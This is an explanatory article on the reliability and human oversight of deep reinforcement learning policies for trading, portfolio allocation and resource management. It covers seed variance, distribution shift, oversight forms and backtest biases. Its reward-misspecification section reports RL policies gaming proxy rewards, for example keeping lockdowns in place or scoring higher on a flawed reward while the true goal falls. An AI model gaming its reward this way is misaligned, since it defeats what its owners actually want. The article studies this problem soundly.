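# Reliability and human oversight of deep reinforcement learning policies in finance and resource allocation

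## How a learned policy makes sequential decisions, and what oversight of it means

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make a sequence of decisions from a numerical score for each one. Deep reinforcement learning stores what the program has learned in a neural network. Companies use it to reorder stock, bid for advertising space and match drivers with passengers, and researchers have tested it widely on historical share prices. It suits problems in which one decision changes the circumstances of the next. A warehouse that orders too much this week has less room and cash next week. A broker who sells a large block of shares in the first minute pushes down the price of the rest.

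### States, actions and the return

The *state* is the situation when the system makes a decision, including the stock on the shelf, the cash in hand and the time of year. The *action* is what the system does, such as ordering 200 units. Each action leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number that stands in for what the owner wants, such as the day's profit. The *policy* is the rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. Real systems rarely observe the whole state. For example, an advertising bidder has data on its own spending but almost none on its rivals' plans.

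Training aims at the sum of rewards over time and gives later rewards less weight. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard formula for this sum, the discounted return from time $t$:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

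Here $R$ is the reward at each step and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives one step later counts as 9.

Suppose a shop sells one product for three days and chooses each day between full price and a discount. While customers are used to the full price, a full-price day earns 7 and leaves their expectations unchanged. A discount day instead earns 10 but teaches customers to wait for the next sale, after which every remaining day earns 4 at either price.

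| Plan | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Return at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount at once | 10 | 4 | 4 | 16.84 |
| Full price throughout | 7 | 7 | 7 | 18.97 |
| Full price, then a discount on day 3 | 7 | 7 | 10 | 21.40 |

A greedy policy, which takes whichever action gives the highest immediate reward, discounts on day 1 because 10 is more than 7. Its return is 10 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 4 = 16.84, the lowest in the table. The best plan waits until day 3 to discount because the sum stops there and leaves out the harm that discount causes afterwards, which the shop may not like. The discount factor also affects which plan is best. With $\gamma$ below 0.5, discounting on day 1 becomes the best opening move. People choose the horizon and the discount factor, so they settle much of what counts as a good policy before training starts.

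Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, simulates a larger version of this problem, with 40 customers arriving in turn and six discount levels. Every discount makes later customers less willing to pay full price. A rule that maximized the immediate margin earned a return of 3.61, while a rule that held the full price earned 3.95. Both rules had some random discounts mixed in. Rawat advises against reinforcement learning where decisions do not affect each other in this way, because an ordinary forecast or a method that treats each decision separately is enough.

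### How the main training methods differ

Value-based methods learn the value of each action. The best known, the deep Q-network (DQN), estimates $Q(s,a)$, the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and choosing well from then on. On the shop's first day, the discount has a Q-value of 16.84 and the full price 21.40, so the policy chooses the full price. An untrained network starts with wrong values and corrects them step by step, moving $Q(s,a)$ toward the reward just received plus $\gamma$ times its own highest estimate for the next state. This target includes an estimate that is still changing, which makes training less stable. A DQN also has to compare all the available actions, so it suits problems with few actions, such as six discount levels.

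An order quantity or a bid can take too many values for a policy to compare them all. Actor-critic methods use two networks, an actor that chooses the action and a critic that estimates how much return will follow. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the actor outputs one exact number, and training shifts that number to raise the critic's estimate. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the actor outputs probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that did better than the critic estimated. A cap limits how far one update can move the policy. DDPG can reuse experience collected by earlier versions of the policy, while PPO needs experience from the current one.

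A poor match between method and action can make training fail. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared six algorithms on deciding how many copies of a web service to run as traffic changes. Copies come in whole numbers, so the researchers had to sort DDPG's continuous output into five bins. A small change in output within a bin didn't affect the reward, so the actor had nothing to learn from it. DDPG ended up running a single copy in all five training runs, though the short training budget may partly explain this.

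All these methods, in their basic form, learn by acting. Developers usually let them act in a simulator, because a half-trained policy makes expensive mistakes in a live market. Offline reinforcement learning uses only recorded decisions and their outcomes, which suits a firm with long records and no accurate simulator. The network also estimates the value of actions that nobody took, but the records contain no evidence to correct those estimates, so a policy that picks the highest value tends to pick an overestimate. Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, lowers those estimates during training, but in Rawat's discount simulation a policy derived from it earned only 3.64, barely more than the short-sighted rule and well below a fixed full price.

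Simple imitation can also compete with reinforcement learning. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested ten algorithms that learn from recorded data. On Atari video games, imitating only the higher-scoring part of the recorded play gave the best result and was one of the least computationally demanding methods tested.

### Four questions about reliability

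A high average return does not show whether repeating the training would give the same result, whether the policy still performs well when conditions change, whether the reward matches what the owner wants, or how bad the worst outcomes are. A policy can do well on one of these criteria and fail badly on another.

Training depends on random choices, including the network's starting weights and the actions it tries early on. A number called the seed fixes these choices. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times on a simulated running robot, changing only the seed. They split the runs into two groups of five, and the two average learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, found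 that a sound comparison of median scores on a set of 26 Atari games takes 50 to 100 runs, while most papers used between 3 and 10.

Newer algorithms have reduced this variation but not removed it. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran PPO 100 times on each of 59 simulated control tasks. On one task, swinging a pendulum upright, 30% of the runs failed, and those failures fell outside the range usually reported, the mean plus or minus one standard deviation. On another, keeping a walking robot on its feet, returns ranged from 200 to 900 out of a possible 1,000. Across the 21 tasks where they could compare four algorithms, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentile of runs averaged 29% of the scale for PPO and 12% for the least variable algorithm. In their tests of ordinary image classifiers, the gap never exceeded 5%.

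Hyperparameters, the training settings that people or a search program choose, usually affect results more than the seed does. Omi and colleagues found that they caused more of the variation in 92% of algorithm-dataset pairings, or 83% after removing outliers. Among the best quarter of settings, hyperparameters and seeds caused about equal variation, so a firm that searches thoroughly avoids much of the risk from hyperparameters but still faces the risk from the seed. In the experiments of Henderson and colleagues, a single change, from a small policy network to a large one, cut PPO's score on a simulated hopping robot from 2,790 to 61. *SoK* (2026), a review of deep reinforcement learning in cybersecurity, finds that papers frequently omit the seeds, the discount factor and the algorithm's settings, so readers often cannot check for these effects.

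These measurements come from games and simulated robots, so they give no failure rate for a stock-ordering policy. A firm also deploys only one policy and can discard failed runs if it has a safe way to test them. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti et al., 2026) points out that two runs with similar returns can behave differently and fail in different circumstances, so testing the return alone would miss these differences. A safety check on one policy is therefore weak evidence about a retrained version.

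Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it meets in use. Wibowo and colleagues identify five places where it can start, illustrated here with examples from stock ordering. The starting state changes when a new warehouse opens empty. The observations change when a data feed starts counting returned goods as sales. The execution of the policy changes when a supplier rounds every order to full pallets. The dynamics change when deliveries take two weeks instead of one, and the reward changes when storage costs double. Robustness to one of these changes is not evidence of robustness to the others. None of the studies that Wibowo and colleagues examined tested a change in the observations or in the execution.

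In the web-service experiment, results depended heavily on the traffic pattern. Zhang and colleagues trained every policy on randomly wandering traffic and tested it on that pattern and five others. PPO never breached the service limits on constant, periodic or steadily rising traffic, but it averaged 14 breaches when traffic came in bursts and 19 when it tripled suddenly. The change in traffic explains only part of this, since PPO also averaged 13 breaches on the kind of traffic it was trained on. The existing method, a well-calibrated rule that adds copies of the service when processors get busy, had 30 breaches on bursty traffic and 15 on the sudden spike, yet it was the cheapest workable option on all six patterns. On bursty traffic, PPO had 54% fewer breaches than the rule but cost 24% more, so whether it is better depends on how much a breach costs the owner.

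People write a reward to stand in for a goal they often cannot measure. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a pandemic simulation in which the reward leaves out the political downsides of lockdowns, and the trained policy keeps strict lockdowns in place even when infections are low. In the same paper, a reward that favors low spending on insulin and hospital visits produces a policy that saves money without reducing the patient's overall health risk.

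Better training can make such a mismatch worse. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) covers nine flawed rewards in four simulations and reports that more capable policies often scored higher on the written reward and lower on the true one. Checking beforehand that the two rewards are correlated gives little protection. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) found a positive correlation in every environment under an ordinary policy, before any optimization, but the true reward fell sharply in all of them after training on the written reward. The correlation was measured in situations that the ordinary policy produced, and training led the new policy into different ones. The shop's discount on day 3 is a small example of the same problem, since the reward ends that day but the shop stays in business.

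*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a higher average reward can hide more safety violations and lower reliability. The DDPG policy in the web-service experiment is an extreme case. On steadily rising traffic, it cost a third as much as the rule but averaged 989 breaches, while the rule had none. The reward did not cause this, because it penalized a breach a hundred times as heavily as running one more copy. The result was identical across seeds.

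Conditional value at risk, one measure of the tail, is the average of a chosen share of the worst outcomes. In an inventory simulation, Rawat compared a method that considers only the mean return with one that accounts for the tail. The second method improved the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from −57.5 to −55.3, with no clear change in the mean return. The gain is modest, and the test covered only the risks included in the simulator.

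### Four forms of oversight

People can oversee a policy by approving each decision before it takes effect, watching the policy act and stepping in, setting limits in advance, or reviewing the record afterwards. The policy's speed and the number of decisions it makes determine which of these a person can carry out.

Having a person approve each decision suits slow systems. Rawat describes a controller for cooling commercial buildings that picks new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and a team working in shifts could confirm each one. The ride-hailing company DiDi assigns drivers to passengers every two seconds, or 43,200 times a day, and each round includes many assignments. Thousands of advertising auctions clear every second. Volume can make approval impractical even when decisions aren't urgent. Reviewing a million combinations of product and warehouse once, at ten seconds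 each, would take about 2,800 hours. The person approving also has to understand the proposal. In Rawat's survey, managers at a budget hotel chain accepted a learned pricing system only after the chain reduced the system's output to a single discount they could interpret.

Watching a policy and intervening takes less work, since people act only when something looks wrong. They may override a single decision, replacing it with their own, or stop the policy altogether. This works if people notice harm faster than it builds up. If a system runs a round every two seconds and someone needs ten minutes to spot a fault and halt it, 300 rounds go through first. Rawat reports that a poorly trained bidding policy can lose millions of dollars within hours, so an alert operator could limit the loss but not prevent it. It also matters whether anyone can undo the decision, since a firm may be able to cancel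 a stock order the next morning but cannot take back a winning bid.

Limits can act as quickly as the policy does. A guardrail sits outside the learned policy and blocks or alters its actions, for example by capping the size of an order. A fallback is the trusted controller or person that takes over when the policy stops or has no acceptable action left. Developers can also build limits into the training itself, or give the policy a narrow task from the start. At DiDi, the learned component only estimates the long-run value of sending a driver to a place, and a conventional matching program assigns the drivers. Someone has to anticipate a danger before they can set a limit against it, so a cap on order size would not stop a policy from placing a thousand small orders for the wrong product.

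People can review decisions afterwards however fast the policy makes them, as long as the system keeps adequate records. Rawat stresses recording the probability with which the policy chose each action, because analysts can use it to estimate how a different policy would have done. Review can only help with later decisions, and frequent retraining limits even that help. Every day, Facebook retrained the policy it used to send notifications, so a reviewer working through last week's records would be studying a policy that had been replaced several times. The finding of Hussing and colleagues applies here, because the replacement may score the same but behave differently.

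People oversee the fastest systems mostly before and after the policy acts, with a stop switch they can use while it is running.

### What a documented deployment has to report

Many papers call their results "real-world" even though the policy never made a real decision. Rawat requires four details before accepting that a learned policy has reached production: what it controlled, how it was deployed, which guardrails and fallbacks surrounded it, and how its developers measured its effect. DeepMind's cooling controller, BCOOLER, meets all four requirements. It recommended settings to the building's existing equipment controllers and handed control back to the old rules when it found no safe action. Its developers alternated it with those rules from day to day so that both ran in similar weather.

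Two well-known studies, one in finance and one in advertising, do not report results from live use. The finance study used a year and a half of detailed NASDAQ order records to train a policy for selling blocks of shares. It tested the policy only by backtest, a replay of history that assumes the policy's own trades would not have changed the prices. The advertising study says its bidding policy is used in industry but reports results only on stored datasets. Finance appears in Rawat's record of deployments only as a historical backtest.

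The right way to test a policy depends on the business. Digital products allow randomized tests, in which some users get the new policy and others the old one. Drivers and passengers in one city affect each other, so DiDi used a switchback test, which alternates the two policies over time in the same place. The Chinese online store Tmall could not legally charge customers different prices at the same time, so its team used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in sales of the repriced products with the change for similar products over the same period.

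The size of a reported gain depends partly on how it is measured. In Rawat's survey, gains range from a fraction of a percent to a few percent against existing systems in live use, and from tens of percent to more than a hundred percent in simulations and backtests. Rawat also treats safety as something to measure in operation, using figures such as how often the cooling controller gave control back to the rules it had replaced.

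## Portfolio agents trained on historical prices

A portfolio agent is a policy that divides a fund among a set of assets, such as shares or cryptocurrencies, and adjusts the split at regular intervals. Researchers train it by replaying past prices. Simple, inexpensive alternatives already exist. An investor can buy equal amounts of each asset and never trade again, a strategy called buy-and-hold. A professional manager may use mean-variance optimization, which estimates each asset's average return and how the assets move together, then finds the mix with the best return for its risk.

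### The standard design

Jiang, Xu and Liang (2017), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for the Financial Portfolio Management Problem*, set out the design that many later papers adapt. Their policy managed 11 cryptocurrencies plus Bitcoin, which served as cash, and chose new holdings every 30 minutes.

The state has two parts. One is a *price tensor*, a three-dimensional block of numbers with the closing, highest and lowest price of each coin in each of the last 50 half-hours. Dividing every price by the coin's latest closing price leaves only relative movements. The other part is the portfolio weights the policy chose last time, which matter because trading costs depend on what the fund already holds.

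The action is a new set of weights $w_t$, the share of the fund in each asset. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. One small network scores each coin using only that coin's price history, and the scores become weights. Because all the coins share this network, it cannot learn to avoid a particular coin. In an earlier version, the network learned to avoid new coins even while their real prices were climbing, because Jiang and colleagues had filled in those coins' missing history with artificial falling prices.

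Prices move between trades, so the weights drift. Let $y_t$ list each asset's closing price divided by its previous closing price. By the end of the period the weights have become

$$w'_t = \frac{y_t \odot w_{t-1}}{y_t \cdot w_{t-1}}$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists item by item and the denominator is the growth of the whole portfolio. To move from the drifted weights $w'_t$ to the new target $w_t$, the fund sells some assets, buys others and pays commission. This multiplies its value by a factor $\mu_t$, slightly below 1. At the same commission rate $c$ for purchases and sales,

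$$\mu_t = \frac{1}{1 - c\,w_{t,0}}\left[1 - c\,w'_{t,0} - (2c - c^2)\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(w'_{t,i} - \mu_t w_{t,i}\right)^+\right]$$

Here $w_{t,0}$ is the weight of cash, $m$ is the number of other assets, and $(x)^+$ means $x$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The factor $\mu_t$ appears on both sides because fees reduce the money left to invest, so a computer starts from a guess and repeats the calculation until the answer settles. At low commission rates, the fraction of the fund lost is close to the rate times the total change in weights:

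$$1 - \mu_t \approx c\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left|w'_{t,i} - w_{t,i}\right|$$

The reward is the average logarithmic growth of the fund after costs, over $T$ periods:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\left(\mu_t\, y_t \cdot w_{t-1}\right)$$

Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying growth factors, so over a given period the policy with the highest reward also ends with the most money.

Suppose a fund puts 5,000 dollars into each of two assets, and one rises 10% while the other falls 5%. The holdings are now worth 5,500 and 4,750 dollars, and the weights have drifted to 53.7% and 46.3%. To return to 50/50, the fund sells 375 dollars of the first asset and buys 375 dollars of the second. At the 0.25% commission that Jiang and colleagues charged, these trades cost about 1.88 dollars, or 0.018% of the fund. The reward for the period is $\ln(1.025 \times 0.99982)$, or about 0.0245.

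Small adjustments like this cost little, but large daily ones add up to heavy losses. If a fund replaces everything it holds once a day and each replacement costs 0.1% of its value, then after 252 trading days it keeps $0.999^{252} = 0.777$ of its money, a loss of about 22% in a year before any gain or loss on the assets. If the broker charges 0.1% on both the sale and the purchase, the loss is about 40%. With a charge of 0.25% on each sale and each purchase, and 48 trades a day, as in the cryptocurrency tests, a policy that replaced everything each time would lose 21% in a day.

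These trading costs are also the main reason to treat the problem as a sequence of decisions. Jiang and colleagues assume that every order goes through at the last price and, as in any backtest, that trades do not move the market, so one decision affects the next only through the holdings it leaves. If trading is also free, each decision has almost no effect on the next, and the task is close to the kind for which Rawat recommends an ordinary forecast.

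In three 50-day backtests in 2016 and 2017, the best-known version of the policy, which uses a convolutional network, multiplied its starting Bitcoin by 29.7, 8.0 and 31.7. Buying and holding equal amounts of each coin multiplied it by 0.82, 1.03 and 2.23. The backtests assume that the fund is too small to move prices, which would soon become doubtful for a fund that grows thirtyfold in under two months. Jiang and colleagues name this assumption, along with perfect execution, as the main weakness of their work. They report one result per network and period, with no range across random seeds. In the first backtest, changing only the network reduced the final multiple from 29.7 to 6.7.

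### From single assets to shared software

The idea of training on trading results instead of price forecasts is older than deep learning. In 2001 John Moody and Matthew Saffell published direct reinforcement, a method that adjusted a trading rule to improve a risk-adjusted measure of the rule's performance and used its previous position as an input. Systems of that generation gave buy or sell signals for one asset. Jiang's design extended the approach to a whole portfolio with continuous weights.

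Later researchers mostly added information to the state. *Self-supervised Clipped-objective Reinforcement Leaning Framework for Risk-aware Portfolio Management* (Mu, 2026) traces additions such as market sentiment, graphs of related industries and intraday data on individual orders. FinRL, a software library that Xiao-Yang Liu and colleagues introduced in 2020, made such experiments much easier to set up. *MIGT* (2025) describes FinRL as compatible with many algorithms and suitable for both single stocks and portfolios.

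Shared software has improved the evidence in some ways and weakened it in others. In *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a review of research up to August 2026, Zhu and Cai (2026) count common datasets and test environments as real progress, because differences in data preparation can outweigh differences between algorithms. But Lin, Yeh and Kao (2026), in *Beyond Model Capacity*, point out that researchers who adopt a library also tend to adopt its benchmark and its treatment of costs without choosing either.

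### What recent backtests found

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Portfolio Allocation* (Sood, Papasotiriou and colleagues, 2026), first presented in 2023, compared PPO with mean-variance optimization on the 11 sector indices of the S&P 500. It used ten overlapping seven-year windows, each with five years for training, one for validation and one for testing. Both methods used 60 days of prices and had the same risk-adjusted objective, but PPO also received measures of market volatility. The backtest left out trading costs. Including them would probably have widened PPO's lead, because PPO changed its holdings less than the optimizer did. The study also did not compare either method with simply holding the sectors, which is a larger gap than the missing trading costs.

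Lin and colleagues made that comparison on 103 Taiwanese stocks. They trained 100 PPO models on prices from 2016 to 2021 and let each model hold its 15 highest-weighted stocks, with a charge on every purchase and sale. *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* (2026), which combines PPO with a language model's analysis of news, also compares one released policy with buy-and-hold.

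| Study | Test period | Cost per trade | Trained policies | Baseline's return | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sood and colleagues | 2012–2021 | None | 5 per test year | Mean-variance: 6.5% a year | 12.1% a year |
| Lin and colleagues | Jan 2025–July 2026 | 0.15% | 100 | Buy-and-hold: 240% in total | 190% in total (median) |
| *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces* | 2019–2023 | 0.1% | 1 | Buy-and-hold: 244% in total | 190% in total |

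Only 29 of the 100 Taiwanese models beat buy-and-hold, and 39 would have done so without trading costs. Lin and colleagues also built random portfolios that traded as often as the models did, and these had a median return of 189%, almost the same as the models'. The models may have had a modest advantage over random choice, but not one large enough to cover their trading costs. The stocks they held gained 0.015% a day more than the full list, while the median model's trading cost 0.028% a day.

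The test's sample is biased because all 103 companies survived to 2026 and were picked partly with knowledge of how they had performed, which inflates every return, including buy-and-hold's. The test period was also a strong bull market, when a passive portfolio is hardest to beat. Even so, a simple momentum rule, which holds the 15 stocks with the largest gains over the previous 60 days, returned 308% at the same charge. That result is fragile too, since trading one day later cut it to 215%, below buy-and-hold.

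An agent can trail an index fund even when trading is free. *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* (2026) reports a backtest without trading costs in which a policy from the first stage of training trailed a fund that tracks the S&P 500 by 2 to 11 percentage points over test windows of 14 to 90 days. These figures come from the best point in training.

### What goes wrong in the policy

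The network in the Taiwanese study could do better than it did under PPO. When Lin and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the momentum rule, 25 of 32 copies beat buy-and-hold. This result shows nothing new about markets, because the researchers already knew that the rule had worked in that period. But when they continued training eight of the copies with PPO, the number that beat buy-and-hold fell from seven to three. PPO was also failing to improve the reward it was meant to maximize. On the training years, a typical random set of 15 stocks, bought once and held, scored higher on that reward than the PPO models did.

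Part of the trouble may be that PPO tries new actions by adding random noise to the network's outputs. When a fund holds only the top 15 stocks, a little noise can push stocks back and forth across the cut-off, and every crossing costs money. With learning switched off, the noise raised the copies' daily purchases and sales from 0.215 to 0.499 of the fund's value. Reducing the noise did not solve the problem. Another possible cause is that the network produces 104 numbers but only 15 of them determine the trade, so PPO also adjusts outputs that had no effect. When the researchers credited only the stocks that the fund bought, five of eight runs ended with a higher reward than they started with, though only on the training years.

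Results also vary widely between runs. Lin and colleagues trained one configuration five times with the same seed, and the results ranged from 83 percentage points below buy-and-hold to 307 points above it. The seed did not fix the order in which the graphics processor added numbers, and the resulting tiny rounding differences may have changed which stocks were selected, and so all the training that followed. Fixing the order makes a run repeatable but slower, and does not narrow the spread between seeds.

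Given this spread, the five seeds per window in the S&P 500 study are few, and the single seed in *An Emerging Retail Portfolio Management Application* gives no idea of the range. Rawat reports that on Atari games, comparisons based on five runs per game show a false improvement more than half the time. More tuning does not solve the problem. Better settings raised the number of Taiwanese models that beat an equal-weight benchmark in the validation years from 67 to 86, but the number that beat buy-and-hold in the test rose only from 29 to 35, which could be due to chance. Picking the best of many backtests adds another bias.

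Concentration makes the variation worse. In the Taiwanese study, pairs of imitation-trained models that began from the same network shared almost 14 of their 15 stocks on an average day, yet their returns differed by as much as 311 points. The difference must come from the one or two stocks they did not share and from how they weighted the rest. A manager who compared only the lists of holdings would have judged the models in each pair nearly identical. Many designs allow far more concentration. For example, the sector policy of Sood and colleagues could put the whole fund into one index.

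A policy's good average return can also come from one kind of market. The policy in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* beat buy-and-hold in only one of five periods, the recovery from May 2020 to December 2021, when it returned 145% against 111%. It lost 10% in the crash of March and April 2020, when buy-and-hold gained 2%, and 39% in 2022, when buy-and-hold lost 29%. The Taiwanese models, by contrast, came closest to buy-and-hold in the falling market of 2022, when 42 of 100 beat it, and did much worse in rising markets. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Reliability Based Bi-Objective Portfolio Optimization*, however, Das, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) report that their PPO policy reduced the risk of large losses in the stressed period, with trading costs included. They tested it on ten global share indices before, during and after the COVID-19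 crisis.

Retraining is the usual response to changing markets. Sood and colleagues retrained their agents every year, and Jiang and colleagues continued training after every half-hour period. The Taiwanese results suggest that a retrained policy can differ greatly from the one a manager approved.

### How each reward distorts the policy

The choice of reward affects how much risk the policy takes. If the reward is the plain return and trading is free, the best action is always to put everything into the asset with the highest expected return, however risky it is. Rewarding logarithmic growth penalizes risk, but only modestly, deducting about half the variance when returns are small. Consider one asset with an expected return of 0.10% a day and a standard deviation of 3%, and another with 0.05% and 1%. Their expected log growth is about 0.055% and 0.045%, so a policy that had to choose one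 would take the first, which is three times as volatile. In the third cryptocurrency backtest, the three networks of Jiang and colleagues suffered drawdowns, or falls from a peak to a later low, of 39% to 49%, compared with 27% for buy-and-hold.

Many researchers therefore use the Sharpe ratio, the average return above a risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. The ratio describes a whole period, while training needs a reward at every step. The *differential Sharpe ratio*, which Moody and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures how much the latest return $r_t$ changes a running estimate of the ratio. In the version that Sood and colleagues used, $A$ is a running average of returns, $B$ is a running average of squared returns, and the risk-free rate is zero:

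$$D_t = \frac{B_{t-1}(r_t - A_{t-1}) - \tfrac{1}{2}A_{t-1}(r_t^2 - B_{t-1})}{(B_{t-1} - A_{t-1}^2)^{3/2}}$$

The squared return creates two odd incentives. While the running average return is positive, the reward starts to fall once a gain passes a certain size. If returns have averaged 0.1% a day with a standard deviation of 0.5%, the reward peaks at a daily gain of 2.6%, and a gain of 4% gets the same reward as a gain of 1.2%. When the running average is negative, the squared term changes sign, and the more volatile of two bets with the same expected return has the higher expected reward. Training can therefore favor gambles after a losing spell, when many investors would want less risk. Zhu and Cai add that a policy can exploit the way its developers estimate volatility or account for borrowed money. Mu uses the name "differential Sharpe ratio" for a different formula, return divided by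 volatility in a rolling window.

Some developers penalize drawdowns directly. *Realistic Market Impact Modeling for Reinforcement Learning Trading Environments* (2026) subtracts a penalty proportional to $(\Delta DD_t)^2$, the square of any increase in drawdown during the latest step. Because of the squaring, a fall of 10 points in one day incurs ten times the penalty of the same fall spread evenly over ten days. The penalty is zero while the fund stays at its low. Training with a drawdown penalty does not guarantee small drawdowns in use. The policy in *Semantic State Abstraction Interfaces for LLM-Augmented Portfolio Decisions* was trained with one, and its portfolio still fell about 43% from its peak. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Factor Investment* (2025) uses a measure of downside deviation instead, because the maximum drawdown is awkward to optimize step by step.

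Rewarding a policy for beating the market often sets the same goal as rewarding it for its own return. Lin and colleagues subtracted the daily return of an equal-weight portfolio from the reward. The policy cannot affect that return, so the subtraction changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their ranking unchanged.

*Regret-Optimized Portfolio Enhancement through Deep Reinforcement Learning and Future Looking Rewards* (2025) bases the training reward on how far the policy's portfolio weights fall short of the best weights in hindsight. Calculating this reward requires future returns, so the developers set it to zero once the policy is in use. A supervisor then has to judge the policy by other measures, such as its returns and drawdowns.

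### What explanations tell a manager

When a policy trades once a day, a person has time to question the portfolio weights it proposes, and several research groups have tried to explain those weights. SHAP, a common tool, compares one output of the policy with its average output and divides the difference among the inputs. If Apple's weight averages 17% and today it is 21%, SHAP might attribute three of the four percentage points to Apple's closing price and one to Alibaba's opening price. LIME, a faster method, varies the inputs around one decision and fits a simple model to the policy's responses.

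de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy of a Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied both tools to a PPO policy that divided money among five stocks and cash. In one LIME example, Visa's high and Alibaba's closing price were among the inputs that pushed Apple's weight up to 21%. An even split across the six positions would give Apple 16.7%, so the chart explains a departure of only about four points.

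De la Rica Escudero and colleagues describe an imaginary investor who is puzzled by a chart showing that Alibaba's opening price raised Apple's weight. The investor remembers that good news about Alibaba had lifted technology shares, and trusts the policy more. But the policy's inputs contained only prices, so the investor supplied that explanation, and a coincidence in the training data could have produced the same chart. The researchers leave tests with real investors to future work.

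*Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization* (2025) uses SHAP to rank the Treasury-bill spread and recent volatility as the main drivers of its policy, and treats this as evidence that the policy relied on meaningful economic patterns instead of spurious correlations. SHAP cannot establish that, because it measures how inputs change the portfolio weights, not whether those weights make money.

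Guan and Liu (2021) take returns into account in *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Management*. They calculate how strongly each input is tied to the policy's reward and compare the result with a linear model fitted in hindsight. The comparison can show whether the policy relied on inputs that turned out to be useful, but only after a manager has had to decide whether to approve the trade. It also explains little when the linear model is a poor approximation, as de la Rica Escudero and colleagues note.

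Attributions can still expose a fault. If a policy leans heavily on a data feed that has stopped updating, or its main inputs change abruptly after retraining, a manager has good reason to stop it and investigate. Attributions are much weaker evidence that the policy deserves its fees. The comparison by Lin and colleagues is more useful for judging that. It covers how much more the chosen stocks earned than the full list, what the trading cost, and whether random portfolios with the same turnover did as well. A manager can calculate all of these from trading records without examining the network's internals. Limits on position size, or a rule that moves the fund into cash, can apply whether or not anyone understands a particular trade.

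### Evidence from live funds

There is very little public evidence of reinforcement-learning policies allocating real funds. The results above, including those from authors at financial firms, come from historical or simulated markets. Sood and colleagues at J.P. Morgan report backtests and leave trading costs to future work. Mu, of Southwest Securities, reports risk-adjusted returns about 20% better than competing methods on data for three Chinese share indices, and assumes the fund can bet against any stock without limits on liquidity.

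In their review, Zhu and Cai find few audited records of AI strategies trading real money, and no general AI method that has earned lasting profits after costs across different markets. The nearest evidence they cite concerns AI investing more broadly, and the "AI" label doesn't show whether a portfolio or fund used reinforcement learning. One study found that AI-managed household portfolios could be concentrated without earning statistically significant abnormal returns. Another found that the early advantage of hedge funds labeled as AI could fade as the technology spread. Zhu and Cai also caution that firms may hold better evidence than they publish, so the thin public record does not prove that such funds don't exist or don't work.

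An audited record in their sense would cover the orders, execution prices, costs and controls for a stated sum and period. For a learned allocator, it would also need to identify each retrained version and every override. Without those two items, an outsider could see that a fund made money but not whether the policy or its human managers made the decisions.

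## How backtests mislead, and how to correct for it

Nearly all the evidence about learned allocators comes from backtests. Some backtests are wrong because the simulation gives the policy information, prices or shares that no investor could have had. Others simulate trading accurately but mislead because the researcher ran many versions and reported the one that did best by luck.

### Errors in the simulation

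*Look-ahead* means that a simulated decision uses information from after its date. Suppose a company publishes its March accounts in May and corrects them in August. If a database files the corrected figures under March, the policy can use them five months early. Choosing a setting after seeing how the test period turned out has a similar effect. Large language models can also introduce look-ahead, because a model trained on text up to 2024 may have learned how a share price moved in 2023. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in their review of 18 studies, *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, that giving such a model only date-stamped documents does not remove what it already learned in training. Zhu and Cai cite a well-known machine-learning strategy whose excess return disappeared once other researchers corrected the look-ahead.

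*Survivorship bias* comes from leaving out companies that failed or left the exchange. If nine shares gain 10% and a tenth goes bankrupt, the survivors average a 10% gain, while an investor who held equal amounts of all ten lost 1%. Backtesting on today's S&P 500 members makes this mistake, because nobody knew years ago which companies would be in the index now. Estimates for mutual funds put the distortion at 0.1 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and Nguyen and Pham (2026), in *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, argue that it is larger for individual shares. The selection can also be less obvious. Xu and colleagues note that FinCon, a team of language-model agents, was tested on portfolios drawn from shares with more than 800 news articles over the training and test periods combined. An investor at the start of the test could not have known which shares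 would attract that much news.

Backtests that ignore trading costs overstate performance most for policies that trade often, which can change which policy ranks first. Training without these costs also means that a policy isn't penalized for trading often. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of a language-model trading system in which including costs lowered the Sharpe ratio from 0.43 to 0.22.

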